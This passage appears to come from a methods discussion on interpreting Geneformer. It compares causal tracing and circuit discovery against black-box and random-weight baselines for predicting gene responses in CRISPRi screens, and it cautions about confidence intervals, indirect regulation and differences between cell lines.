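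Causal tracing passes, and the comparison with the random model does not account for its gain. Geneformer therefore contains some information about which genes respond to which. But moving the gene in the input and reading the output produces just as large a gain, so looking inside the model was unnecessary.

Circuit discovery beats the black-box baseline by 0.008 and, unlike the probe, gains almost nothing with random weights. To confirm that lead, the team would need an interval for the difference between the two scores. If the lead held, the team could say that Geneformer's internals reveal more about gene responses than its outputs do. It wouldn't show that the circuit had found direct regulation, because a CRISPRi screen also counts genes that respond indirectly, through other genes. To show direct regulation, the method would have to match the direct edges of the planted network better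 than it matches the rewired versions. If the gain of 0.017 had appeared in K562 but not in RPE1, the conclusion would apply only to one cell line, or to settings that happened to suit it.
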